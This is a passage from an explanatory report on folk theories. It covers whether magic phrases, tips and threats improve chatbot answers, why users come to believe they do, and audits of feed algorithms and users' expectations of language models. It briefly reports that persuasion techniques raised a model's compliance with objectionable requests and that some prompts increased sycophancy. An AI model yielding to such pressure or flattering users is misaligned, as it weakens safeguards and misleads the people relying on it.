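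The team used 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%. They also used 100 engineering questions from another test, MMLU-Pro, each with ten possible answers. Five models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) answered every question 25 times under each of the nine conditions, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

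No phrase reliably improved accuracy. Testing eight phrases on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each test, of which five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two on each test, so some phrases probably had an effect. Some effects were harmful. The e-mail lowered the Gemini models' scores because they discussed the e-mail instead of answering the question. Even significant differences could be small. For example, the appeal to the user's career changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on GPQA by only four percentage points.

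The story about the sick mother raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost ten points but had no comparable effect on the other four models. The prompt combines a role, a bribe, a death threat and an instruction to complete the task fully, so the result does not show which part helped. A Gemini 2.0 Flash user who believed the prompt helped with engineering questions would have been right, but a friend who copied it into GPT-4o would not have benefited.

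Accuracy on single questions changed much more, rising by as much as 36 points and falling by as much as 35. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 attempts with an identical prompt will differ by 36 points or more about 1.5% of the time. The team made nearly 1,600 such comparisons per model on GPQA alone, so a few large differences would be likely even if the phrases had no effect.

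But chance cannot explain all the swings. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA question 100 times per condition for an earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" shifted GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points. The changes went in both directions and balanced out over the whole test.

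A user who finds that politeness helped with one question may therefore be right about that question, but it is a mistake to expect politeness to help with the next one. The Wharton team found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which phrase, and a user who tries several wordings cannot tell which answer to trust without already knowing the right one.

### Where the belief in emotional prompts came from

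The idea that emotional appeals help has a scientific source. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven encouraging or pressing sentences, including the one about the user's career, and added them to prompts for six models on 45 tasks. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one group of tasks and 115% on a harder group.

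Both figures match the gains from the best of the eleven sentences, which nobody could have identified before seeing the scores. On the easier tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 51.65% with the plain prompt, 51.98% with an emotional sentence, and 55.24% with the best sentence. Picking the best of eleven after the fact would raise the score somewhat even if the sentences had no effect.

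The 115% is the average of two gains, and it comes mostly from very low starting scores. The harder tasks were scored on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. With prompts written by people, the best sentence raised the score from 10.16 to 11.92, a gain of 17%. With prompts written by software, it raised the score from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 213%.

Li and colleagues also had 106 people judge GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and found that emotional wording improved them by an average of 10.9%. Such wording may thus help more with open-ended writing, which the Wharton tests did not examine, than with questions that have one right answer.

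Later work on emotional prompts mostly found small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence expressing one of six emotions, such as fear or anger, before questions from six tests. On three models with downloadable weights, accuracy usually stayed close to that of the plain prompt, especially in mathematics and medicine. It varied more on questions about social situations, where emotion is more likely to be relevant. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry", made little difference.

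The team then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which produced more reliable gains than any fixed emotion. This fits the Wharton finding that the effect of wording varies from question to question. The program learned which emotions led to correct answers from the training portions of the tests, which came with an answer key that ordinary users don't have for their own questions.

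By contrast, a small study by Patel and Liang (2026), *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotion in the prompt made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also made the model flatter or agree with the user more (sycophancy). A user who judges an encouraging prompt by how satisfying the answer feels could easily mistake the flattery for quality.

### The same tricks on newer models

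Companies have since replaced all five models in the Wharton test on tips and threats. Several groups tested tone again in 2026, including Dobariya and Kumar, who revisited their own earlier result. In 2025 the pair had reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of answers right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2025) reported this to general readers. The test had only 50 questions, so the four-point gap amounted to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar ran the same questions on the same model again in *Mind Your Tone* (2026), the gap was 0.4 points.

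They also tried seven tones, from flattery to death threats, on 570 questions in 57 subjects. A follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), used the same questions and models, but with new phrases for each tone and instructions to the models to show their reasoning. The table gives the difference in accuracy between threatening and neutral prompts.

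| Model | First study (May 2026) | Follow-up (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.0 points | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

For three of the four models, the direction of the effect reversed. Someone who had read only the first study might have concluded, on statistically strong evidence, that threats badly damage GPT-5-nano's answers. But that evidence was about particular threats under particular instructions, and threats in general had no stable effect.

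Answer length changed more than accuracy. In the follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 2,195 tokens after a polite prompt and 1,222 after a neutral one, which matters to anyone who pays by the token. Tone may not be the cause, because only the polite prompt lacked an instruction to be brief. The neutral prompt asked for a single letter, and the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text".

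Tests on Anthropic's Claude models don't support threats either. In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) compared five tones on Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models that write code. Neutral prompts had the highest average correctness score, while sarcasm lowered correctness by 9.0% and raised sycophancy by 82.5%. In *Does it matter if you’re polite to Claude?*, a hobbyist who blogs as wonderingaboutai collected 500 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 to prompts in seven tones. All the answers were correct, so the test could not show whether any tone improves correctness, but rude and urgent prompts made the answers 25–30% shorter.

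Promises of reward have also had little effect on newer models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) covers models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that purely verbal incentives appear to have no effect unless they are part of how the task works. Some models and tasks were exceptions, and the tests measured manipulative behaviour rather than accuracy.

Social pressure does sometimes affect language models. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarizes an experiment in which classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. Pressure can evidently change whether a model does something it could already do, but answering a hard physics question correctly requires an ability the model may not have.

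The same distinction may explain why giving a chatbot a role disappoints. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend roles in their user guidance. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn’t ask chatbots to act like an expert* describes a test of expert roles on six models and about 500 difficult questions. The roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. Asking a model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Some models given the wrong field of expertise declined to answer, sometimes in more than ten of 25 attempts. Roles do change the tone and presentation of an answer, and a user who sees a more professional style may assume that the content has improved too.

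### Tricks that work, and tricks that stop working

Some odd-looking prompting tricks do pass controlled tests, such as sending the whole prompt twice. A language model processes text in one direction, so words early in a prompt cannot draw on later ones, but every word in a second copy can draw on the whole first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when models did not reason before answering, repetition beat the ordinary prompt in 47 of 70 tests and lost in none. With reasoning switched on, repetition made no difference or helped slightly. An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating the question within a prompt made no difference on three sets of questions, so the benefit may depend on what users repeat and which model they use.

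Repeating oneself to a machine looks at least as superstitious as offering it a tip, so how silly a trick looks is a poor guide to whether it works. A plausible explanation is a poor guide too, since people can also find one for tipping.

Of all these phrases, "think step by step" has the best record, but it helps less than it used to. Wharton Generative AI Labs found that it modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Models that already reason before answering gained very little and took 20–80% longer.

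Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) measured this kind of decline directly in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 218 programming tasks, using a plain prompt and four more elaborate ones. The elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, or made its results worse, but the newer Qwen model still gained substantially from worked examples. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that the newer GPT model had learned in training to do what the prompts used to elicit.

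A user can acquire a superstition without making a mistake at first. Someone who learned in 2023 that a phrase improved the answers, and has typed it ever since, may now be typing it to no effect. The answers keep getting better as companies release new models, so the user has no reason to suspect that the phrase has stopped working.

### How chance rewards a useless phrase

Psychologists have long studied how actions that achieve nothing can persist. B. F. Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948) describes an experiment in which a hopper offered hungry pigeons food for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner thought the food had first arrived by chance while the bird was making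 some movement. The bird then made that movement more often, so the next delivery was more likely to coincide with it too.

Later researchers doubted that chance had produced the birds' routines. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded more closely what the birds did at each point between feedings. Their pigeons turned and made other movements early in the wait, but all ended up pecking as feeding time approached, whatever they had been doing when food first arrived. If coincidence had selected the routines, different birds should have settled on different movements just before the food came. Much of what Skinner saw was probably the normal behavior of hungry pigeons expecting food, so his experiment is weak evidence that accidental rewards create superstitions.

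Experiments with people support the theory better, but only in part. In 1987 Koichi Ono seated Japanese students in front of three levers and asked them to earn as many points as they could. The points arrived on a schedule that the levers did not affect. Many students fell into a pattern of pulling for a while. One woman began touching other things in the room, and was soon jumping to touch the ceiling with her slipper. Only a few students developed a lasting superstition, so coincidence does not always produce one.

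A chatbot user's situation differs from that of Ono's students because the phrase does reach the model and could affect the answer. The user may also already half believe a theory that makes an effect seem likely, so a coincidence looks like confirmation.

A habit that has been rewarded only some of the time generally lasts longer after the rewards stop than one that has been rewarded every time, because runs of failures are already familiar. After the food stopped, one of Skinner's pigeons repeated its hopping step more than 10,000 times. Chatbot users also get irregular rewards. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times. A user whose favourite phrase fails can therefore reasonably blame bad luck and use it again.

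Suppose a chatbot succeeds at a certain kind of request 60% of the time, whatever the user adds. The user sends a plain request first and adds "I'll tip you $200" only after a failure. Out of 100 plain requests, about 40 fail. The user repeats those 40 with the offer of a tip, and about 24 succeed. Repeating them without the tip would also have produced about 24 successes, but the user never tries that, so the tip seems to work where the plain request failed.

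The habit can form much sooner than that. The chance that a useless phrase succeeds at least twice in its first three uses is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

If 1,000 people each try the phrase three times, about 648 will see it work at least twice, including about 216 who will see it work every time. About 64 will see it fail all three times. The 216 have the most impressive results to report, so on a site where people trade prompts, others are likely to copy their posts.

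Real requests differ in difficulty. If half of them succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the average is still 60%, but most of the failures are hard requests, and a second attempt succeeds on only 37.5% of the failures. The phrase would look less impressive, though still better than the failed prompt it replaced. If the user retries in the same conversation, the model also has its first answer and a sign that the user was dissatisfied, and either might improve the second answer even if the phrase does nothing.

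Now suppose that the phrase really does raise the success rate, from 60% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a user would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

requests with the phrase and as many without it. At ten comparable requests a day, that would take almost ten months, and the company might well change the model in the meantime. By the same formula, a phrase that raised the rate from 60% to 90% would reveal itself after about 30 requests of each kind. Users can therefore learn from experience that an instruction makes a chatbot sarcastic or brief, because the effect is large and easy to see. They cannot learn in this way about a gain of a few points in accuracy.

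### Expecting help and feeling helped

The user in the example has counted successes correctly and only compared them wrongly. People may also misjudge the successes themselves. In medicine, a placebo is a sham treatment that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch and colleagues found something similar in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023). In two experiments with 469 people in total, participants solved word puzzles, in some cases believing that an AI was adapting the task to help them, though no AI was involved. Those who believed this expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had.

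Telling people that an AI will worsen their performance does not easily remove their expectation that it will help. Kloft and colleagues (2024) told some participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would make it worse. Again there was no AI. Both groups expected to do well with it, and both tended to perform slightly better when they thought it was running, apparently because they gathered more information before responding. Belief in a tool can thus slightly improve actual performance as well as create an imagined benefit, so studies of real AI tools need a sham version for comparison.

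These experiments concerned people's performance with an imaginary assistant, and nobody in them tried out a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about magic phrases. A user who has just typed a carefully crafted prompt will probably read the answer more favourably. The right experiment to test this would give people identical answers and tell only some of them that a special phrase had produced theirs.

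*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 365 people chose between a large language model and a smaller, energy-efficient one. Those who picked the "eco-friendly" model rated its quality lower and were less satisfied, although both groups wrote similar prompts. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but because participants chose their own model, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how demanding they were.

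People can also be wrong about something as measurable as time. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which software developers believed the AI coding tool Cursor had cut their task time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. The experiment was not a test of placebos, since the tool was real and many things could have caused the error. But if professionals can misjudge whether a tool saved them time, a chatbot user's impression that a phrase "works better" is weak evidence on its own.

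### What separates a test from a ritual

Despite these results, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that not all prompting is superstition. They compare a language model to an unfamiliar organism, because its makers trained it instead of programming it, and consider studying it through prompts a form of behavioural science. Experiments are easier to run on a model than on a person because researchers can repeat them many times on the same subject. Holtzman and Tan also point out that researchers used prompting to discover that models solve more mathematics problems when they write out their reasoning. Companies later built this into the training of reasoning models.

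They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording works best on a given task, from prompt science, which must make claims that evidence could refute. Adding "Let's think step by step" because it seems to help is engineering at best. The claim that the phrase raises accuracy on mathematics tests is scientific. The later finding that it does little for reasoning models counts as a success for the method, because researchers tested a clear claim and found evidence against it.

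Critics reply that prompts are brittle because a trivial change can alter the answer. Holtzman and Tan treat this brittleness as information about the model. In one of their examples, models could handle a simple code that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but only for shifts that are common on the internet, such as 13. Varying the prompt showed that the models had learned familiar cases rather than the general rule.

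Kosch, who led the word-puzzle study, and Feger make a second criticism, which Holtzman and Tan answer less convincingly. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one can make almost any method look good, much as scientists can by running many statistical tests and publishing the one that came out well. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model never works without a prompt, so a better result from a better prompt is a real capability of the two together. That is true for somebody building a product, provided that the prompt keeps working on new questions. But it does not support a claim like the 115% gain from emotional sentences, because the researchers chose the best sentence and measured its advantage on the same questions. To support that claim, they needed to choose the sentence on one set of questions and score it on another.

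A prompt alone does not show whether the user is testing a phrase or performing a ritual. Someone who believes that a threat makes a chatbot more careful could test this by collecting 60 requests whose correct answers they know and deciding in advance what improvement would count. They would toss a coin for each request to decide whether to include the threat, start a new chat every time, and ask a friend who cannot see the prompts to mark the answers. They would count every failure, and stop using the threat if the two groups scored alike. They would have to repeat the test when the company released a new model.

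Even this would detect only a large effect, and only for one kind of request. Detecting a difference of a few points takes thousands of trials, so users depend on laboratories that can fund them. Users would do better to check the answer than to spend time perfecting a threat.

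## Experiments and audits that check whether the theories are right

Users' theories about feeds are hard to check because usually only the company knows how its feed works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing 25 ranking algorithms themselves and asking people to predict what each would do.

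### Predicting a feed whose rules are known

Each of the 1,250 participants, all in the United States, studied a feed of political posts from X that one of the algorithms had ranked. Each post appeared with its text, date and counts of likes, replies, reposts and views. The feed initially showed six posts from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and participants could add more. After at least a minute, they saw pairs of new posts, one from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth, and predicted which the algorithm would rank higher. They did ten practice pairs with feedback and then 30 test pairs without it. Guessing would score 50% on average, and each correct test answer beyond the fifteenth earned ten cents.

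Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it met three criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | An algorithm that fails only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes to mind easily | Ranks posts by how many first-person pronouns they contain, which few readers would think of counting |
| Compact | The idea forms a single concept | Favours good writing or bad writing, depending on whether a post has more likes than the median |
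| Aligned | The algorithm applies the idea as the person would | Ranks posts by likes, but randomly swaps some of them |

Five algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, factual tone or quality of writing. Participants predicted these correctly 85% of the time, against 54% for the other 20 algorithms. Even the hardest of the five was predicted correctly 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest of the rest.

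People predicted rankings well when large neural networks scored posts for toxicity, factual tone and writing quality, but they did little better than chance when an algorithm only measured what share of a post's punctuation was commas. The software's complexity was therefore not what made rankings hard to predict.

In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three criteria had a significant effect; no single criterion or pair did. The combination's odds ratio was 6.2, meaning that the odds of a correct prediction were 6.2 times as high as the separate and pairwise effects alone would imply. Popowski and colleagues describe this figure as a comparison between meeting all three criteria and meeting none, but adding up all their coefficients gives a ratio of about 9 for that comparison.

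The results fit the theory well, but they don't rule out other criteria. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria, and some of the algorithms that failed them were deliberately odd. The task was also easier than predicting a real feed, where neighbouring posts may have almost equal scores and the ranking is personalized and often changes. Popowski and colleagues expect people to predict most commercial feeds poorly because those feeds combine too many factors to be compact, but they did not test any commercial feeds.

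### Right predictions from wrong theories

Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers rated how closely each description matched the real rule. People whose descriptions matched completely predicted 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, while those whose theories were entirely wrong averaged 55%. The right theory was therefore easy to apply, but few people found it. A total of 133 participants had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them were studying one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. Those 125 were about half of the roughly 250 people studying these five algorithms. The paper gives the share as 61%, which does not match its own count.

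About 8% of participants scored 80% or better with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm she was studying combined likes, reposts and views. Two people studying the pronoun algorithm moved posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old down the ranking and were almost always right.

These participants succeeded because the cue they used was correlated with the real one. In the study's posts, ranking by reposts gave the same answer as ranking by likes for every pair, and ranking by the absence of toxic language agreed with ranking by writing quality in 85% of pairs. Feedback does not correct such a theory, because the practice pairs contain the same correlation. The woman who preferred short posts took her practice results as proof that she was right.

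A theory of this kind fails when the correlation disappears. In an earlier version of the study, people did surprisingly well on an algorithm that divided likes by views, but many had been using unrelated rules. When the researchers reran the test with posts chosen to remove the correlations, accuracy fell.

Suppose an overseer believes a feed ranks toxic posts lower, when it actually ranks badly written posts lower. The theory would correctly predict how the feed treats most posts, since toxic posts are often badly written too. But it would be wrong about polite posts by people still learning the language. The feed would rank those posts low, and the overseer, expecting it to hide only abuse, would have no reason to look for them.

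The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with the common theories that interviewers have collected. When likes, replies and views played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did. Those numbers appear on every post, so they come to mind first. Their prominence may be part of the reason users of real platforms agree that popular posts spread further.

More than 50 participants described adding factors to their theory after a practice answer proved them wrong. Many ended up with a list, such as views, date and whether the post mentioned Trump, but didn't say how the factors combined. Such a theory is nearly impossible to refute, because at least one factor will fit almost any result.

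### Testing beliefs about suppression

Researchers can't check folk theories directly against a commercial platform's algorithm, because they can't see how it works. They can, however, audit the platform by testing it systematically from outside and comparing its outputs for different accounts or inputs.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, examined the belief that Twitter secretly hid some users. Twitter had denied shadowbanning and attributed some restrictions to bugs. In April 2020 the researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles for three restrictions: never appearing in search suggestions, not appearing in search results even for the account's exact name, and having tweets replaced with a notice that they were unavailable.

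Some accounts did have hidden restrictions. About 2.3% of the accounts in and around a random sample of users had at least one, compared with 0.5% in and around a sample of French members of parliament. Restricted accounts also clustered together. In one user's network, about 319 of the 703 accounts were restricted, whereas a bug that struck accounts at random would have restricted about 16.

This makes a purely random bug very unlikely, but another kind of bug, such as a faulty spam filter, could still hit a whole community whose members post in similar ways. So the audit bore out the belief that Twitter restricted some accounts without telling their owners, but left open whether Twitter did so on purpose or for political reasons. The audit also could not detect milder measures, such as showing a tweet to fewer people.

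A user who suspects a shadowban may be wrong. Ibrahim cites a US survey in which 44% of people who diagnosed their own shadowban relied on a drop in likes, views or similar numbers. Suppose 23 accounts in 1,000 are restricted and all of them see a drop, but 20% of the rest also see one because of bad luck or dull posts. Then 218 accounts see a drop, and only about one in ten of those is restricted. In a 2023 study that Ibrahim also cites, Jaidka and colleagues repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots.

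Leaked documents can show what a company intended, which is hard to establish from outside. In 2020 the news site The Intercept published internal TikTok rules telling moderators to keep videos by people they judged too ugly, poor or disabled out of the main feed. TikTok said most of the rules were no longer in use or seemed never to have applied. The documents support the theory held by Karizat's interviewees that TikTok filtered out some marginalized people. They don't show how often moderators followed the rules or whether the rules explain any particular creator's low numbers.

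Published code can confirm a general belief and still mislead people about the details. X's code confirms the belief that reactions help a post spread. But a reader who compares the 2023 weights for replies and likes may conclude that one reply is worth 27 likes, overlooking that the weights apply to predicted reactions, not to those a post already has.

Ibrahim's own audit tested whether TikTok holds back one side in political disputes. It recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The videos concerned Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or US immigration enforcement, but there were too few on immigration to support a conclusion. Ibrahim measured reach as views per follower. When he pooled all the hourly readings on Israel and Palestine, the difference in reach between the two sides had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Such a gap would almost never arise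 by chance if every reading were independent.

The readings were far from independent, because a video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two. The 173,050 readings of relevant videos held only about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. To check the pooled test, Ibrahim assigned accounts to the two sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The pooled test still gave a significant difference 95% of the time.

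When Ibrahim compared accounts instead of hourly readings, the gap almost vanished. If one account is picked at random from each side, the pro-Trump account would have greater reach about 54% of the time and the pro-Israel account about 53%, neither significantly different from 50%. Creators who compare a few of their own posts have even less data and face some of the same problems. One is that large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower, and the pro-Palestinian accounts in the sample were typically 3.6 times as large as the pro-Israel ones.

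Ibrahim concludes that there is no evidence of moderate or large suppression. The margin of error is wide, though, and the true figures could be as high as about 75%, a considerable advantage for the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side. The audit is good evidence against drastic suppression of these accounts, but it cannot rule out a weaker bias or the demotion of individual posts.

### Testing the buttons and other workarounds

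Many users believe that the buttons for refusing unwanted recommendations do nothing. In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested this belief on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. Clicking it pressed a randomly assigned one of YouTube's own buttons in the background.

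No button worked very well. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

A second audit found that "Not interested" worked far better. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then repeatedly tried one method of removing that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, more than any other method. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video.

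The difference probably arises because Liu's automated accounts did nothing between clicks to contradict their complaints, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then watch three others like it. The teams also used different measures. Ricks and McCrosky looked at how similar later recommendations were to the rejected videos, while Liu and colleagues counted videos from a fixed list of channels.

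Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American YouTube users, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used it rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5, lower than the rating for "Don't recommend channel". This ranking contradicts the result from the automated accounts but agrees with Mozilla's. Users may correctly judge how well the buttons work for the way they use YouTube, but misjudge what consistent use could achieve.

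TikTok users have similar doubts about its "Not Interested" button. To test it, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied accounts that had watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, so that several accounts began with the same viewing history. Some copies then skipped every video, while others watched the videos on their topic and marked them "Not Interested". Both methods made videos on the topic less common, and the button was usually more effective, so the belief that it does nothing is false.

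The complaint that unwanted videos come back has more support. When some of the copies changed their behaviour again, the old topic took over many of their feeds, more often when it was cooking or fitness than when it was betting. But these accounts had both stopped objecting to the topic and started watching its videos in full, which could reasonably be interpreted as renewed interest. Someone trying to stay away from gambling might want an earlier refusal to count for longer, while someone who had tired of recipes for a week might not.

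Tests of creators' beliefs about how to get into other people's feeds have had mixed results. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) describes an earlier study that tested the beliefs that engagement, posting time and piling up hashtags make TikTok more likely to recommend a video. The data supported the first two. The evidence for engagement is open to question, though, because a video will collect more reactions if TikTok recommends it widely. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) compared the views of videos with and without supposedly viral hashtags, which creators use in the hope of reaching the main feed. The results suggested that TikTok may have started to give these hashtags less weight.

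Audits also go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier tests, including Boeker and Urman's, more than three years later. Boeker and Urman had found that following an account affected the feed most, but in the new tests watching a video had the largest effect. TikTok may have changed, but the tests may also partly explain the difference. Data that the team requested from TikTok suggested that in some tests the recommender had ignored the automated accounts' likes and follows. Choosing a different measure of personalization could also reverse a finding. A user who adopts a theory because an audit once confirmed it may be relying on a result that no longer holds, or that never applied to ordinary accounts.

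### What people expect language models to get right

People often have to guess which questions a chatbot can handle from those they have seen it answer well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such inferences, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate.

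For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimate, they followed patterns that would make sense for judging a person. For instance, a wrong answer about chemistry lowered their confidence in an answer about metabolism, and they lowered their estimate more when a model failed an easy question than they raised it when a model passed one.

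Language models did not always follow these patterns. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also correctly answered a question about three footballers swapping positions, but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct first answer had become more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly.

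A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user discovers the first model's limits and asks it ten questions, all on arithmetic, which it gets right. The same user assumes the second model is good at mathematics in general and asks it ten questions each on arithmetic, elementary calculus and advanced calculus. It gets 20 out of 30 right, because it fails the elementary calculus questions.

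To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their estimates and used it in place of people. They then scored eight larger models on how well these estimated beliefs matched their performance. Before scaling, the score for one question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate that it will be right, and α is how heavily wrong answers count. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379.

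Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking of the models is weak evidence for this, because all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that setting (α = 99). The low scores are more informative. Nearly all the weight at this setting falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the probability people gave to those answers being wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people gave wrong answers a roughly 60% chance of being right, whichever model had produced them.

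Companies have since replaced all eight models, and current ones would have no trouble with the arithmetic or the footballers. Better models could still surprise people if their remaining failures are just as hard to foresee. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for language models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' success varied greatly even between tasks using the same dataset. Believing that a chatbot is "good at medicine", for example, is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will do a particular medical task. Models' ratings of their own skill were not a reliable guide either.

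Researchers who use language models to simulate people instead of surveying them may make a similar inference, assuming that a model that reproduces known answers will also predict new ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model's predictions with people's on scenarios that were new to the model.

### Accuracy or usefulness

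These experiments and audits test folk theories as predictions or factual claims. Many researchers who study folk theories consider that too narrow. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that folk theory research usually focuses more on what a theory reveals about users' experience than on whether it is true. On this view, a folk theory is practical knowledge, and a good one helps people do what they are trying to do.

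Kempton's thermostat is the classic example supporting this view, because the valve theory is false but often works well for a household. Some theories are also useful in ways that a prediction test cannot measure. The belief that Twitter shows people whatever it wants them to see is useless for predicting which of two posts will rank higher, but Popowski and colleagues accept that a vague theory like this can help someone decide whether to stay on a platform. It may also be unfair to demand accuracy when companies hide the facts and change the system without notice.

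However, users often cannot judge whether a theory is useful. Creators who use coded spelling, for example, never learn how a video would have done without it. Popowski and colleagues add that people with piecemeal theories can be too confident in them because they never combine the pieces and test the result. Accuracy also matters more when a theory becomes an accusation. A creator may lose little by privately believing that TikTok suppresses one side, but a regulator who acts on that belief needs it to be true.

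The two views are closer than they seem, because a theory has to be accurate about something that matters to the person using it. In an example from Popowski and colleagues, someone who browses for entertainment may need to know only that a feed favours popular posts and pushes down inappropriate ones, while someone who posts about recovering from self-harm needs to know exactly which posts the platform treats as inappropriate.

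For oversight, a high accuracy score can be misleading. Suppose a feed handles 1,000 posts and wrongly buries 20 that quote abuse in order to condemn it. One overseer believes that the feed buries only abusive posts. This theory is right about 980 posts, or 98%, but wrong about the 20 that need attention. Another overseer suspects that the feed buries any post containing certain words. This theory correctly predicts the 20 mistakes but also predicts 60 that never happen, so it is right only 94% of the time. The second overseer has to check 80 posts but finds all 20 mistakes.

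## Experiments on what explanations and controls do to people's theories

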